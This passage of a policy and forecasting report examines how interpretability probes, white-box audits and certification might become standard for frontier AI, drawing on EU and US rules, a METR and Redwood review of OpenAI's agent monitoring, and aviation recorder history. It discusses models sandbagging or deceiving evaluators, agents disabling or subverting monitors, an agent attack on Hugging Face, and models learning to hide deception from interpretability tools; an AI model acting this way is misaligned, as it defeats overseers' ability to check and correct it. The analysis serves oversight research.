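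The Code's audit provisions are more ambitious. Signatories must bring in qualified outside evaluators before release. They should receive, "as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits" and chains of thought, as well as a version of the model with few or no safeguards. (Gradients show how a small change inside the model would alter its output, and logits are its raw scores for each possible next token.) The suggested minimum for most evaluations is 20 business days.

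Much depends on the word "appropriate", which the Code's glossary defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something newer. Signatories also promise evaluations that are at least state of the art and that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators, for instance by sandbagging. These duties could become stricter without any change to the Code. If researchers showed that reading activations caught sandbagging that behavioural tests missed, a signatory that withheld activations from evaluators would struggle to defend its evaluations as state of the art.

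At the moment, though, a developer could make a good case for withholding them, because white-box tools had mixed results in UK AISI's sandbagging game and on AuditBench. The Code's examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, red-teaming and model organisms, but not interpretability. It also recognises alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. It comes closest to requiring an explanation of a model when it includes a lack of "appropriate model explainability or transparency" in a long list of possible sources of risk. Signatories must consider the items on that list, but they don't have to make a model explainable.

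A signatory is exempt from using outside evaluators if the new model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. Evaluators who only run behavioural tests can also satisfy the rule, since the required qualifications are expertise in the risk and experience of evaluating models. The rule has some influence beyond the companies that signed. Future of Life Institute (2025) measured eight developers, including Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, against it.

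Much of the evidence produced under the Code will stay private. Signatories send a full report on each model to the EU's AI Office, but they publish a summary only if this is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove sensitive details. A white-box audit could therefore meet every technical part of the 2035 audit criterion and still fail it if nobody published the methods and main findings.

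### American laws and the White House accord

Illinois's SB 315 is the first US law to require independent audits of large frontier developers. It applies to any developer whose models people in the state can use, which in practice means every major one, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The newspaper group CNHI reported that amendments had delayed the start from 2027 and that Anthropic was among those that had asked for changes.

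Illinois's frontier AI safety law requires each covered developer to publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its unreleased weights, and makes sure staff follow the framework. The developer must also hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with these requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law's detailed rules on the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest and on publishing the audit report.

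Such an audit can cover interpretability mainly when the developer's own framework includes it. An auditor can check a company's written claim that it runs probes on all customer traffic, but has much less to work with if the company promises only "appropriate monitoring". This gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because each specific promise is one they could later break.

A developer covered by the Illinois law from the start will go through eight annual audits by the end of 2035, but all eight could fall short of the audit criterion. That criterion requires outsiders to examine individual models before release, while Illinois auditors will examine a company once a year. Still, the law will create steady work for people who inspect frontier developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a wider move from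 documenting safety processes to demonstrating that they work. If white-box methods improve, auditors who already know the companies would be well placed to use them.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on published frameworks and incident reports. A company can't report an incident it never noticed, so these laws encourage monitoring, but they leave the method to the developer. In Illinois, large developers must also publish a report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the report must state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. These reports could help settle the 2035 audit forecast if developers also describe what the evaluators did.

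Two California bills from 2025 dealt more directly with certifiers and auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and a developer with a certified model would have gained a defence in some lawsuits over injury or damage. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. SB 813 is relevant to a forecast because the legal defence would have given developers a reason to seek certification. But it left the hard part, working out how to judge a model, to the designated organisations.

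In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is not legally binding, but it could make outside audits more common. An auditor could meet its terms by examining only a company's controls.

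### What a certificate would need

Certification requires five things, roughly in order, because nobody can validate a test before deciding what it should measure or set a pass mark before knowing how accurate the test is.

| Needed | Closest thing that exists | Still missing for a model's internals |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed property | Broad risk categories in the EU Code, such as loss of control | A property narrow enough to measure |
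| A validated test | Developers' own test sets and collections of planted faults | Known error rates on natural faults in frontier models |
| A pass mark | Each developer's own limits on acceptable risk | A limit that all developers share |
| Accredited assessors | Certifiers of AI management systems | Accreditation to examine a model |
| Rules for recertifying | The Code's rules on updating risk assessments | Rules on which updates require a new test |

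The first certificates that involve activations will probably concern a monitor, because a monitor's performance is much easier to test than whether a model has hidden aims. To test whether a monitor catches at least 90% of requests for help with nerve agents, for example, experts can write such requests and count how many it catches. Certifying that a model has no hidden aims would be valuable, but nobody knows how to test for them reliably. The first certificates would meet the 2035 criterion only if they covered the model as a whole and the standard required certifiers to examine its internals. Even for monitors, people would first have to agree on terms, which NIST's AI 800-4 report found they had barely begun to do.

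For the test itself, GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* offers a useful starting point. GovAI, a research organisation, recommends that companies report what share of their models' output they monitor, what share of simulated attacks reach a human reviewer, what share of those the reviewer escalates, and how long detection takes. If simulated attacks resemble real ones and these shares are independent, the chance that someone escalates an attack is

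$$c \times s \times e$$

where $c$ is the share of output monitored, $s$ the share of attacks sent to a reviewer, and $e$ the share of those that the reviewer escalates. With values of 90%, 80% and 90%, the result is only about 65%. A certificate that covered just one of these stages could make a mediocre system look very good. As far as GovAI knew, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about this kind of monitoring, in which the checks come after the model has acted.

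A standard that sets a pass mark for monitors also has to specify the number of test cases. Suppose the standard requires a monitor to catch 90% of attacks, and the certifier tests one on 100 attacks. For the certifier to be 95% confident that the true rate is above 90%, the monitor would have to catch at least 96. But a monitor that really catches 95% of attacks would fail this test about 56% of the time. With 1,000 attacks, the same monitor would nearly always pass, but someone would have to write all those cases and keep them from the developers.

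Standards for assessors are further along than standards for examining models. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard that doesn't require anyone to examine a model. Similar rules for certifiers who examine a model's activations would be fairly easy to write once people agreed on how to do the examination. European standards bodies are also drafting standards under the AI Act, but they have concentrated on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, rather than on frontier models.

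Recertification could be the biggest practical obstacle. If a full evaluation takes the Code's suggested 20 business days, a developer that updates its flagship model every month would rarely have a current certificate. The Code offers a partial solution. Signatories must finish a new risk assessment before releasing a deliberate change that materially undermines the old one, but they can skip parts of the process for a model similar to one already assessed. They establish the similarity with benchmark scores and a review of known differences.

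Matching benchmark scores wouldn't be enough for a certificate based on activations, because two versions of a model can score the same even though a probe trained on the old version no longer works on the new one. Going by Duan's experiments, a standard could require a quick check after quantization and a full retest after fine-tuning. Someone would still have to confirm this on frontier models.

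### METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, David Rein of METR and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents for misconduct. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the exercise as a pilot. They could read OpenAI's internal code and documents and the monitors' prompts and settings, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They mainly asked how much of the agents' activity the system covered and whether an agent could disable or subvert it.

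OpenAI tightly controlled the practical arrangements. Its staff accompanied the reviewers on site, and the reviewers used company devices that never left the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The review took place over 16 working days, slightly fewer than the EU Code suggests for most evaluations.

Rein and Kaufman found several weaknesses. OpenAI has told METR and Redwood that it fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but neither group has verified the fixes. The review covered the system only as it was on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it. Nobody outside the company can therefore say how well the current version works. Adding a follow-up visit to future reviews to test the fixes would take little extra work.

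The review also estimated that the system could monitor between 75% and 94% of the traffic from internal agents that ran on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. If the 90% threshold in the 2035 monitoring criterion had applied to this traffic, two skilled reviewers with access to the code couldn't have established whether OpenAI met it. Better logs would narrow the range, but until developers keep them, their own claims to cover 90% deserve some scepticism, even when made in good faith.

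OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a short summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI removed, though they expect more openness in future evaluations. UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities* points out that the pilot was not meant to provide full public transparency. These terms are reasonable for a trial run but would be a serious problem for an audit the public relied on.

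METR has worked under different publication terms. After METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring in March, Anthropic received a 26-page report and some METR staff saw a redacted version, according to METR (2026). The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was more open. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI for six days and published a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. With a statement like this, a company can protect its secrets and readers can still learn whether they are missing something that matters.

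All three reviews depended on the developer's cooperation. A company that can decline to invite reviewers back has some influence over them without changing a word of their report. Readers might reasonably worry about that influence even if no reviewer gave in to it. Illinois will remove part of the problem by requiring large developers to hire an auditor every year, but developers will still choose which one.

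Deep access to a company also differs from access to a model's internals. Rein and Kaufman asked about code, settings and coverage, which they could study without reading any activations. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers gave evaluators access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and to a lot of private information about how they used and monitored AI. Outside reviewers are gaining access quickly, but so far they have mostly used it to study organisations and text. If that continues, outside audits could be routine by 2035 and still not meet the criterion.

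### Access, secrets and security

An auditor who sees only text can't check a developer's claims about a model's internals. For example, an outsider would need the model's activations to repeat Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.6's unstated awareness of being tested. Access to internals is most clearly justified when a developer uses evidence from them to argue that its model is safe.

Developers have legitimate concerns about audits and disclosure. Anyone who stole a copy of the weights could run the model without its safeguards, and the EU Code calls for signatories to limit the number of people with access to unreleased weights. The Straits Times reported that companies also worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Long audits take up engineers' time and can delay a release. Publishing too much about a monitor can help attackers avoid it.

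Most of these concerns apply far more strongly to weights than to activations, and an audit often doesn't require moving either off-site. The EU Code allows several arrangements for outside evaluators after release, including remote access through an interface, work on the developer's premises, and hardware the developer supplies. The OpenAI pilot combined on-site work with company devices. There is no obvious reason an auditor couldn't study activations the same way.

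Alternatively, the auditor could send in an experiment and receive only its results. The auditor supplies labelled texts and code for a probe, and the developer's computers run the model, train the probe and return the scores. In a model with the dimensions of Anthropic's earlier example, a 10,000-token transcript produces about 1.9 billion activations, but the probe's score is a single number, from which a competitor could learn very little.

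The weakness of this arrangement is that the auditor has to trust the developer to run the experiment on the right model. To check this, the auditor could watch the run on site or compare the model's answers with those of the version customers use. The auditor could also include texts whose correct labels only the auditor knows, which would expose careless work but might not catch a developer determined to cheat.

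People who need closer access can undergo the background checks that the Code already specifies for staff and contractors who might be able to read unreleased weights. When evaluators test a model after release, the Code normally bars the developer from delaying or blocking publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, unless publication would materially increase the risk. Applying the same limit to audits before release would give developers time to fix a weakness without letting them hide it.

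These compromises largely answer the security objection to sharing activations under supervision. They don't fully answer it for weights, which some audit methods, such as the training used in UK AISI's sandbagging game, need to change. A developer could do the training on an auditor's instructions, but that would take more of its employees' time. The more serious objection, which better access arrangements can't fix, is that nobody has yet shown that white-box tools add much to a good behavioural audit.

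### What could become standard without a new law

Of the three uses, white-box audits stand to gain the most from existing rules. Illinois will make ordinary audits routine, and the EU could make access to activations routine by applying or revising its Code. The Code's chairs recommended reviewing it regularly, such as every two years. If the Commission reviewed it every two years from 2025, it would have four chances to add interpretability before 2034, when releases start to count towards the audit criterion. The AI Office could also ask developers why their evaluators didn't receive activations, which might be enough to change what companies consider appropriate.

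A shortage of auditors probably wouldn't prevent this. Suppose five developers each released four flagship models a year, and each audit took four people 20 working days. That would be 1,600 person-days a year, or the work of seven or eight full-time auditors. Thorough white-box audits might take ten times as much effort, which would require about 75 specialists, but that is still achievable over eight years. It would be harder to get four of the five leading developers to publish the results, especially if some of them didn't sign the Code or sold little in Europe.

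Monitoring with probes could become standard without a legal requirement, because it already saves developers money. Current rules matter more for what evidence becomes public. None requires a developer to publish how it monitors customers' requests and what share of them it monitors, and the monitoring forecast can't be settled without that information. If a developer includes those details in its framework, an Illinois auditor could check them.

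Current rules do the least to support certification, since none gives any organisation the job of certifying a frontier model. The AI Act allows European standards for general-purpose models, and a company that followed one would be presumed to comply, but that presumption is not a certificate. A standards body could start a voluntary certification scheme now without new legislation, but it would need a test that works and a reason for four leading developers to take it.

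## How long inspection methods took to become standard in other industries

Existing rules leave the timing of all three uses largely open, but the history of other industries offers some evidence about how long adoption takes. One way to use that evidence is reference-class forecasting, in which a forecaster takes the spread of outcomes in similar past cases as a first estimate, then adjusts it for how the new case differs. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who developed the theory behind the method, found that people tend to underestimate how long their plans will take, partly because they pay too little attention to how similar plans turned out.

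The result depends heavily on which cases the forecaster picks. An activation probe is both cheap software, which can spread in months, and a safety device, and some safety devices have taken decades to spread. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) faced a similar choice in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, when they looked to other fields for lessons on governing AI models that companies use internally. They reviewed fields that included experimental aircraft, nuclear reactor research and new drugs, then concentrated on those most like AI in how fast, widely and irreversibly harm can spread, mainly biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides. Their criteria suit their question, but the history of pesticides is little help in estimating how long a tool for inspecting machines takes to become standard.

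Flight recorders, crash recorders in cars and security certificates for computer products are closer matches for interpretability, though not exact ones. Each provides evidence about a complex machine, partly for outsiders, at a cost to the company that makes or runs it.

### Seven histories

The lags in the table run from the first practical device to the date a legal requirement took effect. The exceptions are voice recorders, where the lag starts with the study that showed they were feasible, and security certificates, where it starts with the creation of the American scheme. "No evidence" means only that no evidence was found.

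| Method | First working use | Wide voluntary use | Legal requirement | Lag | What closed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight data recorders, US | 1953 | No evidence | July 1958 | 5 years | A regulator, once a reliable device existed |
| Cockpit voice recorders, US | 1960 | No evidence | July 1966 | 6 years | A regulator, to help accident investigators |
| Digital flight recorders on older aircraft types, US | Early 1970s | No evidence | May 1989 | About 17 years | Accidents |
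| Common Criteria security certificates, US | 1997 | No evidence | July 2002, for national security systems | 5 years | A large buyer |
| Crash recorders in cars, US | 1974 | Between 1994 and 2010 | None when the regulator dropped its plan in 2019 | At least 45 years | Carmakers |
| Crash recorders in cars, EU | 1974, in the US | No evidence | July 2022, for new types | 48 years | A regulator |
| Cockpit image recorders | 2005 | No evidence | None by March 2026 | More than 20 years | Nothing yet |

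The median lag is 17 years, with a range of 5 to at least 48 years. The median is fragile because it depends on a single case, digital flight recorders, whose lag varies with the end date used. *Aviation Recorder Overview* (Grossi, 2006) explains that a 1972 rule required digital recorders on aircraft types certified after September 1969. Airlines could keep older designs, including newly built Boeing 737s, under the 1957 rules until the late 1980s. If the 1972 rule is used as the end date, the lag for digital recorders is two years or less, and the table's median falls to 6 years.

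The seven cases are also not all independent, since four come from American aviation and two concern the same device in cars. Adding non-destructive testing of pressure vessels and validation of banks' risk models would make the set more varied. Both are arguably closer to an AI audit too, since they examine something before people rely on it, whereas a recorder helps mostly after a crash. With so few cases, the difference between the methods that took five or six years and those that took decades is more informative than the median.

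### Why some gaps closed quickly

American officials tried to require flight recorders before a suitable one existed. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, drafted a rule in the early 1940s, postponed the deadline three times and withdrew the rule in 1944. It tried again in 1947 and gave up a year later. The third attempt succeeded because manufacturers had introduced a practical crash-protected recorder in 1953. A law requiring developers to supply a verified explanation of a frontier model's behaviour would probably fail today for the same reason the first two rules did.

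The Civil Aeronautics Board's *Flight Recorders* (1957) sets out the dispute over the third rule. Supporters thought recorders might have been of some value in about 25% of the accidents the board's analysts had studied. Opponents thought the figure was far lower, doubted that the recorder was reliable, and estimated that it would cost the scheduled airlines about $9 million over five years. The board accepted part of the cost argument. It required recorders only on large aircraft certified to fly above 25,000 feet, because these were expensive enough to absorb the cost and would fly in conditions the airlines had little experience with. Frontier AI laws similarly limit their requirements with thresholds for computing power and revenue, so cost alone needn't block a narrow interpretability requirement.

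Voice recorders took six years to become standard on airlines' turbine-powered aircraft. The regulator proposed a rule in December 1963, more than three years after the 1960 feasibility study. The Federal Aviation Agency's *Civil Air Regulations Amendments* (1964) followed only six months later, in June. Airlines then had about two years to fit the recorders.

The American government used its power as a buyer to promote security certification of computer products. Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of these products. *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes a partnership that two federal agencies formed in 1997, under which accredited laboratories tested products against the standard. From July 2002, federal policy required agencies to buy evaluated products for systems that handled classified information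 or intelligence. The policy exempted earlier purchases and allowed delays when no evaluated product used the latest technology.

A government that buys frontier models could create demand for certificates the same way, probably faster than a legislature could impose them on every developer. But the certificates might not be worth having. GAO found that evaluations had uncovered flaws that vendors then corrected, but that nobody had measured how well the process worked. A certificate meant only that a product met its vendor's security claims. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, said in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) that the evaluations had some benefit but weren't cost-effective.

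### Why other gaps stayed open for decades

Digital flight recorders reached older aircraft slowly because of the cost of replacing equipment that already met the rules. Accident investigators asked for better recorders for 30 years, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had taken over as regulator, repeatedly cited cost as its main reason for refusing. It changed the rules in 1987 and 1988, after a series of prominent accidents.

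Carmakers adopted crash recorders almost entirely by choice. In 1974, General Motors began selling some cars with airbags and a simple recorder that used fuses to show whether the system had sent the signal to open the airbag. According to *Recording Automotive Crash Event Data*, by Chidester, Hinch and colleagues, the recorders in GM models from 1994 could also estimate the change in speed during a crash, and those in some 1999 models kept speed and braking data from the last five seconds before a crash.

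These recorders reused sensors and computing that the airbag needed anyway, much as a probe reuses activations. They were also useful to the company. When airbags in one type of vehicle occasionally opened without a crash, the stored data showed very short jolts, which engineers traced to small stones or debris hitting the underside. The engineers then made the sensor less sensitive to such jolts.

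Even so, fewer than 10% of vehicles had recorders in 1994, according to the trade magazine CLM. In 2006 NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, set technical standards for any recorder a carmaker chose to install. In 2012 it proposed making recorders compulsory because the remaining manufacturers seemed unlikely to add them. It dropped the plan in 2019, when nearly every new car had one. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Event Data Recorders* (2019) reports that about 92% of 2010 models and 99.6% of 2017 models had recorders.

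This history shows that a legal requirement can be a poor measure of adoption. In the United States, car recorders took between 20 and 36 years to reach wide voluntary use, passing the halfway mark sometime between 1994 and 2010. The European Union did make them compulsory, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) of 26.1.2022* applied to new types of car from July 2022 and to all new cars from July 2024.

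NHTSA's 2006 approach could also work for AI. A regulator could keep probes voluntary but require any developer that claims to use them to report the probes' coverage in a standard form. That would supply much of the evidence needed for the 2035 monitoring forecast.

### A recorder that nobody had to install

Cockpit image recorders film the cockpit to show investigators what the crew did and what the instruments read. In April 2000, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents but can only recommend changes, asked the FAA to require the recorders on airliners by January 2005. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2000) cited several investigations that had lacked information about the cockpit. A committee of industry, union and government experts concluded in December 2001 that the technology was feasible, according to the NTSB (2004).

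According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *TSB Recommendation A03-08* (2026), the board backed the video recorders in 2003 because of the Swissair Flight 111 crash, which killed all 229 people on board. Canada's regulator promised to require the recorders, but by 2005 it was waiting for other countries to agree on a common rule. In December 2012 it announced that it would take no further action. Meanwhile, in a test on an FAA aircraft, investigators had extracted more than 50 measurements from video that matched data from the digital flight recorder. The test also exposed weaknesses, but international bodies went on to publish technical standards.

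No major aviation authority has made the recorders compulsory on large airliners. The FAA has cited concerns about pilots' privacy, data security and cost, and opponents fear that others could use recordings for purposes other than accident investigation. An FAA committee was still exploring these problems in 2025. The Canadian board closed its file in March 2026, judging further progress unlikely. It still believes the recorders would help, but considers the remaining risk low because investigators have other recorded data.

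That last reason could also hold back white-box audits. If behavioural tests and chain-of-thought monitoring remain good enough for most decisions, a regulator could agree that looking inside a model is useful and still decline to require it.

A regulator's promise isn't a reliable sign of adoption. After Swissair 111's recorders stopped nearly six minutes before the aircraft hit the water, the US and Canadian safety boards asked in March 1999 for two combined voice and data recorders on each new airliner, one near the cockpit and one near the tail. The FAA agreed within ten days and promised to propose a rule by the end of the summer. It didn't publish a proposal until February 2005, and neither the proposal nor the final rule required the paired recorders. The final rule did require voice recorders on larger airliners to keep two hours of sound instead of 30 minutes, which the NTSB (2008)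 noted with approval.

AI developers have a concern similar to the pilots', since an audit finding could be used in a lawsuit or reach a rival. To encourage operators to install voice recorders voluntarily, the FAA once promised not to use the recordings to seek civil penalties or act against a licence. Similar protection might persuade AI developers to publish more audit findings, but it would also make those findings less useful for holding developers to account.

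### The methods that histories leave out

Writers on technology have more reason to trace methods that caught on than methods that didn't. A forecast based only on adopted methods has survivorship bias because it leaves out the failures.

If a forecaster left out the two methods in the table that have no legal requirement, American car recorders and cockpit image recorders, the median lag would fall from 17 years to 6, and the share of methods that became compulsory within ten years would rise from three in seven to three in five. Adoption would also look certain, because every remaining method became compulsory. The median and share for all seven methods do not depend on whether those two ever become compulsory, since both have already gone more than 17 years without a requirement.

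For probes, this choice determines whether the median lag ends before or after the deadline. Google had probes in production by January 2026. A lag of 6 years from then ends in early 2032, and a lag of 17 years ends in early 2043. If the forecaster counts car recorders only once and accepts voluntary use as adoption, the median lag is about 11.5 years, which ends in mid-2037.

Seven cases still don't remove the bias. Cockpit image recorders are well documented because two national boards kept asking for them, whereas a method that engineers tried and quietly abandoned may have left no record. A better study would take all the proposals made at one time and track what happened to each. The NTSB's recommendations would suit this well because, according to The Air Current, the agency asks for a formal reply to each one and eventually records whether the response was acceptable. Researchers could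 do the same for AI by listing the methods in Sharkey and colleagues' 2025 review of interpretability and checking on each one every year.

A method that has not been adopted may still be adopted later. The Air Current suggests that the crash of Air India Flight 171 could finally persuade lawmakers to require cockpit video, though it expects strong resistance. The table therefore lists such a case as "not required so far".

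### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The most obvious difference from other industries is that developers replace AI models within months. This should make certification slower to become standard, or even prevent it from doing so. Route Fifty's *GAO: Common Criteria is not common enough* (2006) reported that evaluation took so long that agencies often found only older versions of products on the approved list.

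Common Criteria offered a partial remedy by letting vendors request a check of only what had changed in a new version. This kind of check is harder with a language model. A software company can list the modules it has rewritten, but further training can alter weights throughout a model, and nobody can tell from a list of those changes how the model's behaviour has changed.

However, the fast replacement of AI models should help monitoring become standard sooner. Much of the delay with digital flight recorders came from aircraft that stayed in service for decades under old rules. An AI developer has no comparable fleet to refit and can add a new probe when it releases its next model, or sooner.

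The small number of developers also points to earlier adoption of monitoring. Airlines needed about two years to comply with the voice recorder rule because they had to buy and install equipment, while an AI company can deploy software across all its traffic in weeks. This applies less strongly to audits, because auditors still need time and permission. But under the 2035 criteria, refusals by two of the five listed companies are enough to keep a practice from becoming standard, however quickly the other three act.

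A flight recorder also measures quantities that people already understand, such as altitude, which means the same thing in every aircraft. A pattern of activations may have no agreed meaning even within one model. The lack of an agreed meaning should delay certification and any audit that aims to uncover hidden motives. It matters much less for misuse probes, because experts can define a dangerous request and test whether a probe catches it.

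But regulators don't always wait for a method to provide deep understanding before they require it. Early flight recorders scratched lines on metal foil that moved about six inches an hour, so the last minute of a flight took up a tenth of an inch, and investigators had to read it through a microscope. Grossi writes that they could at best establish what had happened, without much certainty about why. Regulators required the recorders anyway, and better ones followed. Crude white-box audits could similarly become routine long before anyone can provide the strong form of interpretability.

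Most of the historical methods only keep a record, so a mistaken reading doesn't interrupt a flight, for example. A monitor that meets the 2035 criterion must be able to trigger action, so its mistakes can affect customers. This difference should push the estimate for monitoring only slightly later, because Anthropic has already tested a probe-based system of this kind on real traffic with very few refusals.

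Accidents could speed up or slow down the adoption of interpretability. Airliner crashes cannot be hidden and investigators normally publish their findings, whereas an AI failure may stay inside a company, which would remove some of the pressure that helped to bring in digital recorders. A public disaster could create that pressure quickly, but regulators might require wider monitoring of text instead, as OpenAI largely chose to do after the attack on Hugging Face. An accident would favour interpretability mainly if investigators showed that text-based monitoring had missed something that activations would have revealed.

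Monitoring with probes therefore belongs with the methods that took five or six years to become standard, and could be faster. White-box audits could follow either pattern, depending mostly on whether a regulator or a large customer asks for them and whether cheaper evidence remains good enough. No recognised body yet certifies frontier models by examining their internals, so the lag for certification hasn't begun. Even if that lag were as short as it was for Common Criteria, a working scheme would have to exist by the end of 2030 for certification to become standard by the mid-2030s.

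## What experts expect and how their forecasts have fared

Expert forecasts draw on what researchers know about language models, which base rates from aviation and cars do not, but many of the experts have a stake in the answer. In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that researchers would find a reliable way to scan AI models for problems within five to ten years. In May, Neel Nanda (2025) argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that current lines of research would not produce highly reliable checks on superintelligent systems, meaning systems far more capable than people. Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and used to believe the opposite.

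The two forecasts are compatible. Amodei was writing about most problems in advanced models, and Nanda about near-certainty in systems that don't exist yet.

### Amodei's goal and his longer estimate

Amodei stated a company goal of reaching the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also gave a personal estimate, saying he would "bet strongly" that, on its current trajectory, interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between April 2030 and April 2035. He compared this to an MRI scan. A developer would scan a model for problems such as tendencies to deceive or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks, train it to correct what the scan found, and scan it again. He gave no probability for either claim. The goal is weaker than a forecast because companies often set goals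 they expect to miss.

His optimism came from recent research. Sparse autoencoders had separated more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Researchers had also begun to trace the steps between features. For example, when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". In Anthropic's first auditing game, some of the successful teams had used interpretability tools effectively.

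Amodei's figures also show how much work remained. He thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million features would be at most 3% of them. Working by hand, researchers had found only a small number of circuits, and he expected a model to contain millions. His estimate therefore depended on automating most of the work.

Dario Amodei worried that even five years might be too slow, because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He therefore wanted export controls on chips, which he thought could give democracies a lead of a year or two and allow more time for interpretability to mature. He opposed requiring companies to scan their models at that stage, since nobody knew what such a law should ask for, but he supported requiring them to disclose how they use interpretability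 before a release. Such disclosures would help settle the 2035 audit forecast.

Amodei had reasons to want people to believe his estimate. Anthropic was hiring interpretability researchers, investing in interpretability start-ups, and planning to sell the technology to industries that need explanations for decisions. The case for export controls is also stronger if a working scan is close but not yet available. The estimate may still be right, but these interests are a reason to look for support from people with less to gain.

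One of Amodei's smaller predictions has done badly so far. He thought interpretability was the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that autonomous AI is dangerous. The most alarming public evidence since then is probably the attack on Hugging Face, which investigators reconstructed from what the agents wrote and did.

The 2035 audit forecast doesn't depend on the scan, because auditors can meet its criterion with much cruder tools. Even if his longer estimate is right, the scan could come too late to affect the forecast, since the criterion counts models released from January 2034 and the last 15 months of his range fall after that date.

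### What would count as meeting the 2027 goal

By late 2026, the published results fell well short of the goal. The best tool on AuditBench was black-box, and an agent using Anthropic's natural language autoencoder found a planted fault in at most 15% of runs when the agent had no training data to search. Anthropic may have better tools that it hasn't published. It may also have more than a year left, since "by 2027" could mean the end of that year.

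The wording also doesn't specify whether "most model problems" means more than half of all cases or more than half of all kinds of problem. A method that always detected flattery and never detected sabotage might pass under the first definition, because flattery is common. "Reliably" also needs a limit on false alarms, because otherwise a method could succeed by flagging every model.

A fair test would give auditors a mix of sound models and models with faults that nobody planted, without telling them which were which. The auditors would have to work from activations or weights. They would need to identify at least 15 of 20 faulty models, or 32 of 50, to show with 95% confidence that their true detection rate was above half. A second team would examine the same models using only text, because interpretability could find most problems and still add nothing to ordinary testing.

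No such collection of faulty frontier models exists yet, so Anthropic could reach its goal in 2027 but struggle to prove it. The most likely outcome is an argument over whether a narrower result counts.

Missing the goal should lower confidence in the 2030 to 2035 estimate, but only moderately. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the field is progressing quickly or slowly, and that Anthropic has a 40% chance of meeting the goal if progress is quick and 5% if it is slow. After a miss, the probability of quick progress falls from 50% to

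$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.60}{0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 39\%$$

### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

Nanda gives six reasons why interpretability won't achieve "high reliability", which he tentatively suggests might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He once found it convincing that people must look inside a model to know whether it is deceptive, because a capable, deceptive model could behave perfectly in every test, while faking its own internal computations seems much harder. He accepts that behavioural tests have deep flaws, but objects that people who make this argument don't hold interpretability to the same very high standard as behavioural tests.

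| Nanda's reason | A reply |
|---|---|
| The tools miss things, because models spread concepts across many neurons and the tools are inexact | A tool can still be useful for the problems it does find |
| Nobody knows what is really happening inside a model, so progress is hard to measure | Researchers can plant faults and check the tools against them, though natural faults may be harder to find |
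| Models contain a long tail of odd rules and half-learned habits | Important abilities such as deception may be in the tidier part, as Nanda himself guesses |
| Nobody can prove that a model contains no deception | Knowing whether deception is rising or falling may be enough |
| Most of the best results come from small or old models | AI systems could do much of the extra work, though they would add errors of their own |
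| A capable model could learn to make its computations unreadable | Developers can avoid training against their interpretability tools |

The fourth reason matters most for audits and certification, because both depend on how far a clean result can be trusted. The reply about trends helps a little, since a developer could track signs of deception from one model to the next without proving that deception was absent. But a fall in those signs would be as ambiguous as the drop in alerts about Google's Carbon model, because models might only be getting better at hiding deception.

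In principle, researchers could avoid having to prove that a model contains no deception by running only the parts they understand, which would remove any deception in the rest. This would work if they understood 99.9% of the model and the remainder didn't matter much. If they understood only about 3% of its concepts, the reduced model would barely function.

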